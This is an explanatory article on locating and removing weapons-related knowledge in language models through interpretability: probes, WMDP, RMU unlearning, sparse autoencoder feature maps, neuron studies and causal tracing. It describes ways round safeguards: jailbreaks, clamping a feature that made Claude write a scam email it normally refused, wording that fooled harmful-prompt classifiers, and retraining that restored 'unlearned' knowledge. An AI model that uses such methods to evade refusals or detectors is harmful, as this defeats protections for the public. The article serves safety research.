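# Locating weapons-related knowledge inside AI models with mechanistic interpretability

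## What would it mean to locate a dangerous capability inside a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large collections of text and pick up some knowledge that could help a person build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Nobody entered this knowledge by hand or has a list of it. Some researchers hope to use interpretability to make such a list, and perhaps to remove some of the knowledge from the model.

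In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that researchers who could look inside models might be able to block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering what its developers trained it to refuse) and "characterize what dangerous knowledge the models have". He compared this to a medical scan. The first scan would find a problem, the developer would treat it, and a second scan would show whether the treatment worked.

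Developers now rely heavily on training models to refuse, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Amodei points out that there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks and that the only way to find one is to try it. If developers could fully locate that knowledge and remove it, a jailbreak could succeed and still yield nothing useful. The gain would be larger for open-weight models, because anyone can download one, train away its refusals and run it without filters. Removing the knowledge is one of the few safeguards that could still work in a downloaded copy. Locating the knowledge would also change safety assessments. Assessors today mostly ask questions and grade the answers, and a poor answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it is withholding it, or that the assessor asked badly. An inventory of the knowledge inside the model could in principle distinguish these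 cases.

People mean several quite different things by "locating" knowledge, and how much of this is realistic depends on which one they mean. Telling them apart requires a rough picture of how a language model works.

### The parts of a language model

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers fixed by training. There are usually billions of them, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes anew as it processes each prompt. Any knowledge a model has before it receives a prompt must be in its weights, and its activations show some of that knowledge in use.

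The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, typically thousands of numbers long. A transformer, the standard design, is a stack of layers, each of which reads the residual stream and adds something to it. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

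$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its share. Because layers only ever add, the stream at any depth is the initial vector for the token plus the sum of everything that the layers have written so far. This is what makes it sensible to ask what one component contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

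Neurons are the hidden units of the MLP. Leaving out a constant term, the standard MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h + b_i)\, v_i .$$

Neuron $i$ measures how well the stream matches its pattern $k_i$. The function $\sigma$ turns that match into a firing strength, and the neuron adds its fixed vector $v_i$, scaled by that strength, to the stream. The patterns and vectors are weights, and the firing strengths are activations. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes information, while the MLPs often recall facts.

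A single neuron usually responds to more than one topic, and often to concepts that look unrelated. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. Researchers therefore look for features, meaning directions or units in the activations that correspond to a recognisable concept, often using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to break activations into such features. Some concepts do not fit a single direction, and superposition remains a hypothesis. But if it is even roughly right, a model has no separate set of neurons for virology that could be removed, because the neurons that help represent virology also help represent other things.

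### Four meanings of "locate"

A harmless fact, that Austin is the capital of Texas, can show how the meanings differ. Amodei describes a model being asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together then trigger "Austin".

The weakest claim is that someone can *read* from the activations that the model is dealing with Texas. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled prompts and tested on new ones. A probe can achieve high accuracy partly by memorising its examples, so Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on randomly assigned labels as a control. The gap between the two accuracies, called selectivity, indicates how much the activations themselves contribute. Even a good score shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use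 it.

A claim about *influence* goes further and holds that some part of the model causally affects the answer. To test it, a researcher has to intervene. One way is ablation, which sets the part's activations to zero or to some neutral reference value. If $M$ measures performance on questions about Texas, then the necessity of a part $S$ is

$$\mathrm{Necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{M(\text{model with } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{intact model})}.$$

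Barez and colleagues pair this with sufficiency (how much performance remains when the researcher replaces everything except $S$) and specificity (how much the effect is limited to Texas questions). They also advise comparing the results with those for random parts of the same size. A researcher can also swap activations between prompts. If copying in the activations from a prompt about Los Angeles changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, the model was using the information in those activations.

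To say that a fact is *stored* in a particular part of a model is to make a claim about its weights. Activations at some point in the network may strongly affect the answer while carrying information that other weights supplied. The test is to change only the suspected weights. If the claim is right, the model should no longer give the fact in response to direct questions, paraphrases or questions in other languages, or use it in longer chains of reasoning, but it should still answer unrelated questions correctly.

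The strongest claim is *exclusivity*, meaning that the knowledge is stored in those weights and nowhere else. To show this, a researcher would have to disable the weights and then fail to recover the fact by any means, including further training. The edited model could be compared with one that never learned the fact. If the edited model learns it much faster, some of the knowledge probably remained. No finite set of tests can prove that nothing remains, and there is also reason to doubt exclusivity. Barez and colleagues note that transformers can represent and process the same information in many places, so a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

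Each weaker claim can hold while the next one fails. Suppose a probe detects "Texas" almost perfectly whenever a prompt mentions Dallas. A researcher deletes that direction from the activations, but when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model still answers Austin because it has also learned a direct association between the two cities. The probe can read the concept, but deleting it has no influence on the answer. Now suppose that in another model the deletion does destroy the answer. The researcher traces the "Texas" direction back to the weights that wrote it and disables them. The model no longer connects Dallas with Texas, but it still completes "The capital of Texas is" correctly because the link from Texas to Austin is in later layers. The researcher had found weights that influence the answer and mistaken them for the weights that store the capital. Finally,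 suppose the researcher edits those later weights and the model no longer completes the sentence with Austin. When asked which state has Austin as its capital, the model may still answer Texas because it learned the reverse association through other weights. The edited weights would then store the fact, but not exclusively.

Amodei's hope suggests several uses, and some require more than others. Reading may be enough for an alarm that goes off when a conversation turns to a hazardous topic. Influence might be enough to switch off hazardous knowledge in a model that runs on the developer's own servers, if the developer controls what happens inside the model and the knowledge can't reach the output by another route. An open-weight release needs something close to exclusivity, because other people can retrain the model. In a safety assessment, an assessor learns something definite by reading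 hazardous knowledge in the activations, but can't conclude from finding none that none is there. Barez and colleagues list that inference, from a failed probe to an absent property, among the inappropriate uses of probing.

### Knowledge, capability and willingness

A second ambiguity is what the researcher is trying to locate, which could be a model's knowledge, its ability to use that knowledge in a task, or its willingness to answer. A model can have some of these without the rest. For example, it can contain the information that yeast needs warmth and sugar but be unable to work out why a particular loaf failed to rise. Another model could be able to diagnose the loaf but decline because its developer restricted it to questions about tax.

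A model's willingness to answer a request has its own internal correlates. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers found a direction in the residual stream associated with refusal, and changed how readily models refuse by intervening on it. Finding such a direction teaches researchers a good deal about refusal but little about where the withheld knowledge is located.

An outside tester easily confuses a model's unwillingness to answer with ignorance, since both produce a wrong or missing answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) separates the two by testing whether a prompt, password or trigger can bring the answer back without changing the weights. If one can, the knowledge was concealed. Otherwise, the paper classes it as erased. This criterion is workable but lenient, since the paper acknowledges that light further training can restore some "erased"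 knowledge. Stricter terms are suppression, for knowledge that is still in the weights but no longer comes out, and removal, for knowledge that is no longer there.

Capability is probably the hardest of the three to locate. Carrying out a long task draws on planning, error correction and general reasoning, which developers wouldn't want to delete because the model uses them for everything else. Current methods are also poorly suited to locating capability, because most techniques for tracing a computation explain how a model produced a single token. Barez and colleagues describe behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as a remaining challenge. So although people speak of locating dangerous capabilities, most experiments target knowledge, in the hope that a plan will fail if one necessary piece of knowledge is missing.

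### WMDP: a public stand-in for hazardous knowledge

To study the removal of dangerous knowledge, researchers need a way to measure it, but a public list of the most dangerous questions and answers would help attackers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test designed to avoid this problem. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI led the project, and a consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. (Reports from March 2024 give 4,157, the size of the first release.) Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

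The questions are called a "proxy" because the writers chose knowledge that is a precursor to, a neighbour of or a component of the truly dangerous kind, and left the dangerous kind out. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team dropped anything that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts screened the biology and chemistry questions for sensitive material, and outside lawyers helped to assess the set against US export controls.

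Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions, which they had excluded from the public set as too sensitive, to test whether the stand-in tracks the dangerous knowledge it represents. A model's accuracy on these private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after the researchers tried to remove the knowledge. This is decent evidence for biology, but it does not cover cybersecurity or chemistry.

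A WMDP score measures knowledge directly and the other two properties only indirectly. The benchmark counts whichever letter from A to D the model gives the highest probability, so it can score a model that might refuse to write out the answer. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because, as Li and colleagues point out, it may lack the reasoning ability to combine what it knows into the steps of a project. This reservation weakens as models get better at reasoning. When the benchmark appeared, TIME gave the example of GPT-4, which scored 82% on the biology questions even though research at the time suggested that it was no more useful to a would-be bioterrorist than the internet.

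Low scores are more contentious. Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. That is plausible for a model that never learned the material, but much less clear for one that someone has altered to lower its score. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told TIME that such a test might not show whether information had truly left the underlying model. A score can also fall because the model has broken down. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), interventions strong enough to cut accuracy on the cybersecurity questions also caused the model to give empty responses to about 90% of a sample of prompts.

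### RMU: the standard method for comparison

Li and colleagues published a removal method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), alongside the benchmark. Unlearning methods aim to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Later researchers have widely used RMU as a comparison.

RMU needs two collections of text. The forget set represents the knowledge that should go: for biology, the research papers from which the question writers had worked, and for cybersecurity, relevant passages from the code-hosting site GitHub. The retain set represents what should stay, and here it was ordinary text from Wikipedia. The researchers copy the model, freeze the original for reference, pick a layer $\ell$, and draw a random direction $u$ of length one, which they keep throughout. They then train the copy to make the following loss small:

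$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \lVert h(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 \; + \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $h(x)$ is the copy's activations at layer $\ell$, and $h_0(x)$ is the frozen original's. The first term pushes the activations on forget-set text towards $c\,u$, a vector that carries no usable information for the rest of the model and whose length $c$ sets. The second term penalises changes to the activations on retain-set text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that penalty. Training runs for a few hundred batches and changes only MLP weights in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. When the trained model processes text that resembles the forget set, its later layers receive noise instead of a usable representation, and its answers get worse.

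The first release used a method called CUT, which steered activations along the difference between prompts describing a novice and prompts describing an expert. This was meant to make the model more like a novice. Further experiments by Li and colleagues showed that the direction did not matter. The effect came from making the activations larger, and a random vector of the same length worked just as well.

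RMU therefore locates very little. The researchers chose the layer (the seventh in one model, the fifteenth in another) by searching for the one that gave the best scores, and they chose the MLPs because earlier research associates them with factual knowledge. Success at layer seven shows that disrupting activations there disrupts the answers, but not that the weights there store any knowledge of virology.

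The 2024 results from Li and colleagues were nonetheless striking for the time. They tested three open-weight models and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Two of those subjects are closely related to the material they wanted to remove.

| Accuracy (%), before → after RMU | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
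| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU reduced hazardous-knowledge scores most of the way to chance, while the overall MMLU score fell by two points at most. On Zephyr-7B, the best of three rival methods reduced the biology score only to 43.8% and lost about seven points of MMLU. The last two rows show RMU's side effects. Introductory virology scores fell to roughly chance in two of the three models, so RMU had removed, or at least disabled, a good deal of legitimate science closely related to its target. The researchers did not attempt chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the general damage.

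Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was only hidden. Linear probes trained on the activations of models altered with CUT did little better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks had succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but it produced gibberish from the altered model after 2,500, though they tried this on only two prompts. But when they trained an altered model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered, and they concluded that their method does not mitigate the risks from open-weight models. They recommended it for models that users can access only through a developer's interface. Other researchers have since found that much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge persists.

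RMU now serves more as a baseline than as a leading method. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that gets lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU accuracy on two small models. *RA²* (2026) still includes RMU in its comparisons and reports that RMU lowers Zephyr-7B's scores to 27.3% in biology and 26.7% in cybersecurity. Both papers are from late 2026 and run tests on Zephyr-7B, which was released in 2023.

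## What do maps of a model's features show about weapons-related content?

RMU lowers a model's scores on hazardous topics but doesn't show developers where the model represents those topics. Some researchers instead map the model's features. They break its activations into features that people can recognise, label as many as they can, and search the labels for dangerous subjects. Anthropic published the best-known map of this kind in 2024, and some of its features related to biological weapons. The conclusions a developer can draw from such a feature depend a good deal on how researchers make the map.

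### Why neurons looked like the wrong unit

Many neurons are hard to describe because they fire on unrelated text. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In an example from *DUNE* (2026), an automated system labelled a neuron "mathematical limits and infinity". The neuron fired on a formula containing a limit, but also on a mention of Roscoe's House of Chicken and Waffles and a sentence about someone who ended up on the federal no-fly list.

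Superposition would explain this. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, used networks small enough for researchers to work out fully how unrelated concepts come to share a neuron. Concepts can share neurons because they lie along nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere little with each other. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, so a concept written along one barely registers along the other. Any given text also involves only a few of the concepts a model has learned, so the small overlaps seldom add up to much.

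### How a sparse autoencoder makes a map

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. Researchers train it on activations collected from the model, which itself stays fixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write its first half, the encoder, in the form on the left below. The second half, the decoder, is on the right:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

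Here $x$ is a vector of activations, and $f$ is a much longer list of feature strengths. The function $g$ is traditionally ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and the $b$ terms are constants. The decoder holds one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by that feature's strength and adds up the results to give $\hat{x}$, an attempt to rebuild $x$. In the classic version, training makes the following loss small:

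$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\Big].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and so favours reconstructions that use only a few. Researchers choose $\lambda$ to set the balance between the two terms. They also have to fix the length of the decoder's directions, for example at one, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to compensate, making the penalty ineffective.

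For example, suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers, but the model has to represent three foods. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$ for bread, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for cheese and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for olives. A text about bread produces the activations $(2, 0)$. An encoder that uses the same three directions, with all constants at zero, computes 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. Only the bread feature is active, and the decoder rebuilds $(2, 0)$ exactly.

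A text about bread and cheese, each at strength 2, has activations $(1, 1.73)$, and the encoder gives 1, 1 and 0. These are the right features at half their true strengths, and the squared error is 1, a quarter of the squared length of $x$. The method therefore works best when few concepts are present at once. The penalty also tends to make a trained SAE's feature strengths slightly too low, which researchers call shrinkage, and a little of each feature remains in the error. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the total loss for the bread text is 0.2 if the SAE gives the true strength of 2, but 0.1975 if it gives 1.95.

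At this point the features have numbers but no names. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a 2023 experiment on a very small model, in which researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A language model wrote a short description of each feature. Another model used only that description to predict how strongly the feature would fire on given text, and the description was scored by how accurate the predictions were. Features scored higher than neurons on this test, and also with a human judge who didn't know which were which. These scores should be compared with a baseline, though, because SAEs trained on models with random weights can also do well on common measures.

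### The 2024 map of Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many of the features were abstract, and the same one would fire for a concept in several languages and in pictures. Anthropic's public example was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers clamped this feature, fixing it far above its usual range while the model ran, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

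The paper, also on the Transformer Circuits Thread, lists features that might matter for safety, including those for security vulnerabilities and backdoors in code, deception, power-seeking, and dangerous or criminal content such as the production of biological weapons. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Generative AI Research Reveals More About How LLMs Affect Security*, the feature for backdoors also fired on hidden cameras and on jewellery with a concealed USB drive, so a label based only on code would have missed that the feature covers hidden devices in general.

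Clamping some of these features changed the model's behaviour. Setting a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum produced hateful text mixed with outbursts of self-condemnation, which the researchers found unnerving. Clamping a sycophancy feature made the model praise the user extravagantly. Claude normally refused to write a scam email, but it wrote one when researchers turned up a feature that responds to such emails. This last result is the most relevant here. The model could presumably already write a scam email, so clamping mainly changed its willingness to do so.

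The researchers cautioned against reading much into the existence of these features, pointing out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying in the real world are different things. The same distinction applies to weapons. A model needs some representation of biological weapons to summarise the history of an arms-control treaty, and also to recognise and refuse a dangerous request. We should therefore expect any model trained on news articles to have a feature for biological weapons, whether or not it could explain how to make one.

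### Using features to detect bioweapons-related prompts

If a feature map can at least recognise the subject, it might help flag harmful prompts. To test this, another Anthropic team, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024). They compared classifiers that used SAE features as input with a baseline, a linear probe on the raw activations. They took activations from the middle layer of an 18-layer research model and of Claude 3 Sonnet, and gave the SAEs extra biology text so that they would form finer biology features. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and a set written by people.

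The features did best on unfamiliar formats. For one test set, the team translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewrote them in encodings such as base64. On that set, the feature classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe 0.90. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one; guessing gives 0.5.) In one example, text-message spelling changed the raw probe's classification of a student's innocent question about recovering from pneumonia, while the feature classifier correctly labeled the question harmless.

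On the human-written prompts, however, the raw probe did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet, and these prompts are probably the better guide to real use. The best way to read the features also differed between the two sets of prompts. Features did best on synthetic prompts when the classifier took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, but on human-written prompts it was better to use only the values at the last token. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the first approach, which gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features, overfits to quirks of the synthetic data.

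The team found one such quirk by looking at which features the classifier relied on. A feature for an irrelevant aspect of style counted heavily as evidence of harmlessness, because in the training prompts that style happened to go with harmless requests. When the team added wording to harmful prompts to trigger this feature, both classifiers called almost all of them harmless. Wording chosen by inspecting the raw probe had much less effect. The features exposed a flaw in the raw probe that its own weights had not revealed, which is good evidence that features are easier to inspect. But the result also means that the maps can help an attacker who gets hold of them, and that a high AUC on synthetic prompts is weak evidence of performance against someone who is trying to get past the classifier.

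The team also tried decision trees, which classify a prompt through a few yes-or-no checks on features. A two-level tree used three features, including one that fired on mentions of dangerous pathogens, and a person could follow its every decision. The trees were less accurate than the main classifiers. Bricken and colleagues judged raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable where accuracy matters most, and they asked readers to treat the study like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

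Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that plain linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than SAE-based probes did. Probes that used a handful of SAE features could do well on prompts like those in training, but they did worse than plain probes on unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's team had seen roughly the reverse on translated and encoded prompts, possibly because it had trained its SAEs on extra text from the field it wanted to detect. DeepMind's team later gave SAE research a lower priority.

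*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) is more favourable to SAEs, reporting that SAE-based probes outperform probes on raw activations when little computing power is available while the model runs. When more is available, it recommends describing the monitoring task to the model and then applying a probe to the resulting activations. Arora and colleagues, citing two other studies from 2025, say that supervised methods often outperform SAEs. On the whole, a developer who has labelled examples and wants only accuracy has little reason to start with an SAE, and the stronger argument for using features is that people can read them.

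### What the maps leave out

SAE maps are not complete enough to serve as an inventory of a model's dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's researchers reported that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers could find features for only about 60% of them in the dictionary with 34 million features. Anthropic estimated that finding all the model's features with the same method would take more computing power than training the model had taken.

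The gaps probably aren't random. The SAE's training loss is averaged over ordinary text, where specialist knowledge about weapons is rare, and a feature for a rare concept reduces that loss far less than a feature for a common one. Training the SAE on more biology text helps, but only with subjects the researchers thought of in advance.

Bricken and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a classifier only on the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. It recognised harmful prompts about as well as the features did. They didn't investigate further, but they suggest shrinkage as one explanation, since it would leave a weakened copy of every feature in the residual. Another possibility is that the residual contains information about the subject that no feature represents. Either way, deleting every feature labelled as dangerous would leave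 enough information for a simple classifier to recognise the topic.

Which features appear also depends on choices the researchers made. A larger dictionary often splits a feature into several narrower ones, such as "cheese" into "blue cheese" and "melted cheese". The number of features about a subject is therefore a poor measure of how much the model knows about it.

Absorption, which results from the sparsity penalty, is a bigger problem for safety work. If a model represents a text about Paris as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, "city" and "Paris", an SAE with a feature for each direction activates both at strength 1 and incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE with a single feature pointing halfway between the two can rebuild the same vector at strength $\sqrt{2}$, with a penalty of only about $1.41\lambda$. Training favors the smaller penalty, so the Paris feature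 absorbs the "city" part, and the feature labelled "city" fires for London and Madrid but not for Paris. Similarly, a feature labelled "dangerous pathogens" could fire reliably in every test and still miss a pathogen that has its own feature.

Barez and colleagues list both problems among the failure modes of SAEs, along with "dead" features that never fire, duplicate features, and instability between training runs. Instability means that two SAEs trained on the same model, differing only in their random starting values, can learn different dictionaries. Two assessors could therefore examine the same model and list different hazardous features without either making a mistake.

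### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups went back to studying neurons, which don't have this last problem because they are part of the model. Nobody has to train a dictionary to obtain them, and every assessor sees the same ones. It was not yet clear whether people could interpret them.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features as units for tracing circuits, which are small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Their main test was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let $m$ be the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. To test a circuit $C$, the researchers set everything outside it to its average activation and calculated

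$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the whole preference. They also did the opposite, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest, in which case a value near 0 shows that the circuit had left nothing important out.

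Arora and colleagues found that neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the MLP's output, in which the contributions of all the neurons are already mixed together. Using the firing strengths of individual neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Around 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. In a second test, on questions like the one about Dallas and Austin, the researchers found small groups of neurons that handled the step from city to state, and they could change the model's answer by intervening on them.

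On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped establish the older view. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V-shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation. He proposes that neurons mostly grow by branching out from one concept to related ones, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

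The essay's main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The audit counts "poles" instead of neurons, because a neuron in this type of model can fire positively or negatively and the two signs may have different roles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do one main job, though many also have closely related minor roles. Roughly 7% combine two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

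Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, pointed out that the 90% is not comparable with the 1.7% that commentators set beside it. The 1.7% comes from Cammarata's 2023 work at OpenAI and is for GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. With modern AI tools, Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but the result depends far more on what counts as "one main meaning".

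Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that readable neurons would provide a guarantee. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This second objection seems more serious for an inventory of dangerous knowledge, because a procedure combines mostly ordinary steps, and every neuron involved might have an accurate but innocent label.

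Two studies from November 2026 examine more precisely how readable neurons are. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, report that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found a neuron that contributes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The texts that trigger this neuron seem unrelated, but its output is the same name each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

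That result is compatible with the example from *DUNE*. A neuron may respond to different texts across a dataset and still do only one thing in any given text. Its label alone may mislead a researcher, who can often tell what the neuron is doing by also looking at the context and the neuron's output. So the dispute is only partly about definitions, because the amount of context a researcher needs determines how much work a complete map would take.

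The number of neurons a model needs for each token may grow with the model's size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from a single model. In that model, keeping only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts selected for each token raised prediction loss by 2.9%. The post applies the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. This is a pseudonymous blog post, so it deserves less weight than the other work, but the pattern is plausible. If it holds, a full account of a large model's behaviour on any one prompt would be longer, even if each neuron in it were easier to read.

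Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons in open-weight models as detectors of harmful text. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons by their descriptions, the texts that activate them most strongly and their contributions to the output, without training on labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. The approach could therefore be useful for a new kind of misuse for which nobody has collected examples yet, but it doesn't replace a probe where good examples exist.

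### Which kind of locating this is

Nearly all of the evidence about weapons concerns reading, the weakest of the four senses of "locate". SAE features, plain probes and selected neurons can all detect with fair accuracy that a text deals with a harmful subject. Part of that accuracy comes from the wording of the prompt, though. A user who asks about a pathogen has already stated the subject, which is why keyword search works at all. A classifier that detects the subject in the activations shows that the model represents it, but the model may contain no information about it beyond what the user wrote.

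A model can recognise a topic well without knowing how to carry out a related procedure, even when the subject is harmless. A small model may have a clear feature for croissants that activates on recipes, photographs of bakeries and the word in six languages, and still give instructions that produce a flat, greasy roll. To show that activations carry the procedure, a researcher would need more specific evidence, such as a probe that separates correct steps from plausible wrong ones when the prompt doesn't reveal the answer. The classifiers described above separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so they don't test for knowledge of a procedure.

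Evidence that features influence a model's output comes mostly from subjects other than weapons. Clamping features changed Claude's tone, its description of itself and its willingness to write a scam email, and interventions on neurons changed the grammar and state capitals in models' output. These results make it reasonable to expect that weapons-related features affect what a model writes about weapons. Researchers have separately tested, on small models, whether switching such features off also stops a model from answering hazardous questions.

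None of this work shows where the knowledge is stored, or whether it is stored in only one place. A map of Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer describes activations at one point in the network, and the weights that produced them could be in any earlier layer. Neurons have a practical advantage over SAE features because each neuron consists of specific weights, so a researcher who finds one that matters for an answer knows which weights to change. The model may still produce the fact after the change if other neurons also supply it.

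## Does finding where a fact is processed reveal where it is stored?

To delete a fact, a developer needs to know which weights hold it. Researchers have often looked for those weights with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They usually call the method causal tracing when they use it to study how a model recalls facts. In 2022 it appeared to show where language models store facts, but later results suggest that it is better at finding where a model processes a fact than where it stores one.

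### Causal tracing, step by step

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes causal tracing as running the model three times on such a prompt.

In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the ordinary prompt, saves the activations, and notes the probability of "Paris", say 0.90. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower". The noise hides which landmark the sentence is about, and the probability drops to, say, 0.10. The last run uses the same noisy input, but the researcher replaces the activations at one token and one layer with the saved clean ones, and the model computes the remaining layers from there. If the probability rises to 0.60, the restored activations carried much of the information the model needed to produce "Paris".

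For the correct answer $y$, the effect of restoring token $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(i,\ell) = P_{*,\,\text{restore}\,(i,\ell)}(y) - P_{*}(y),$$

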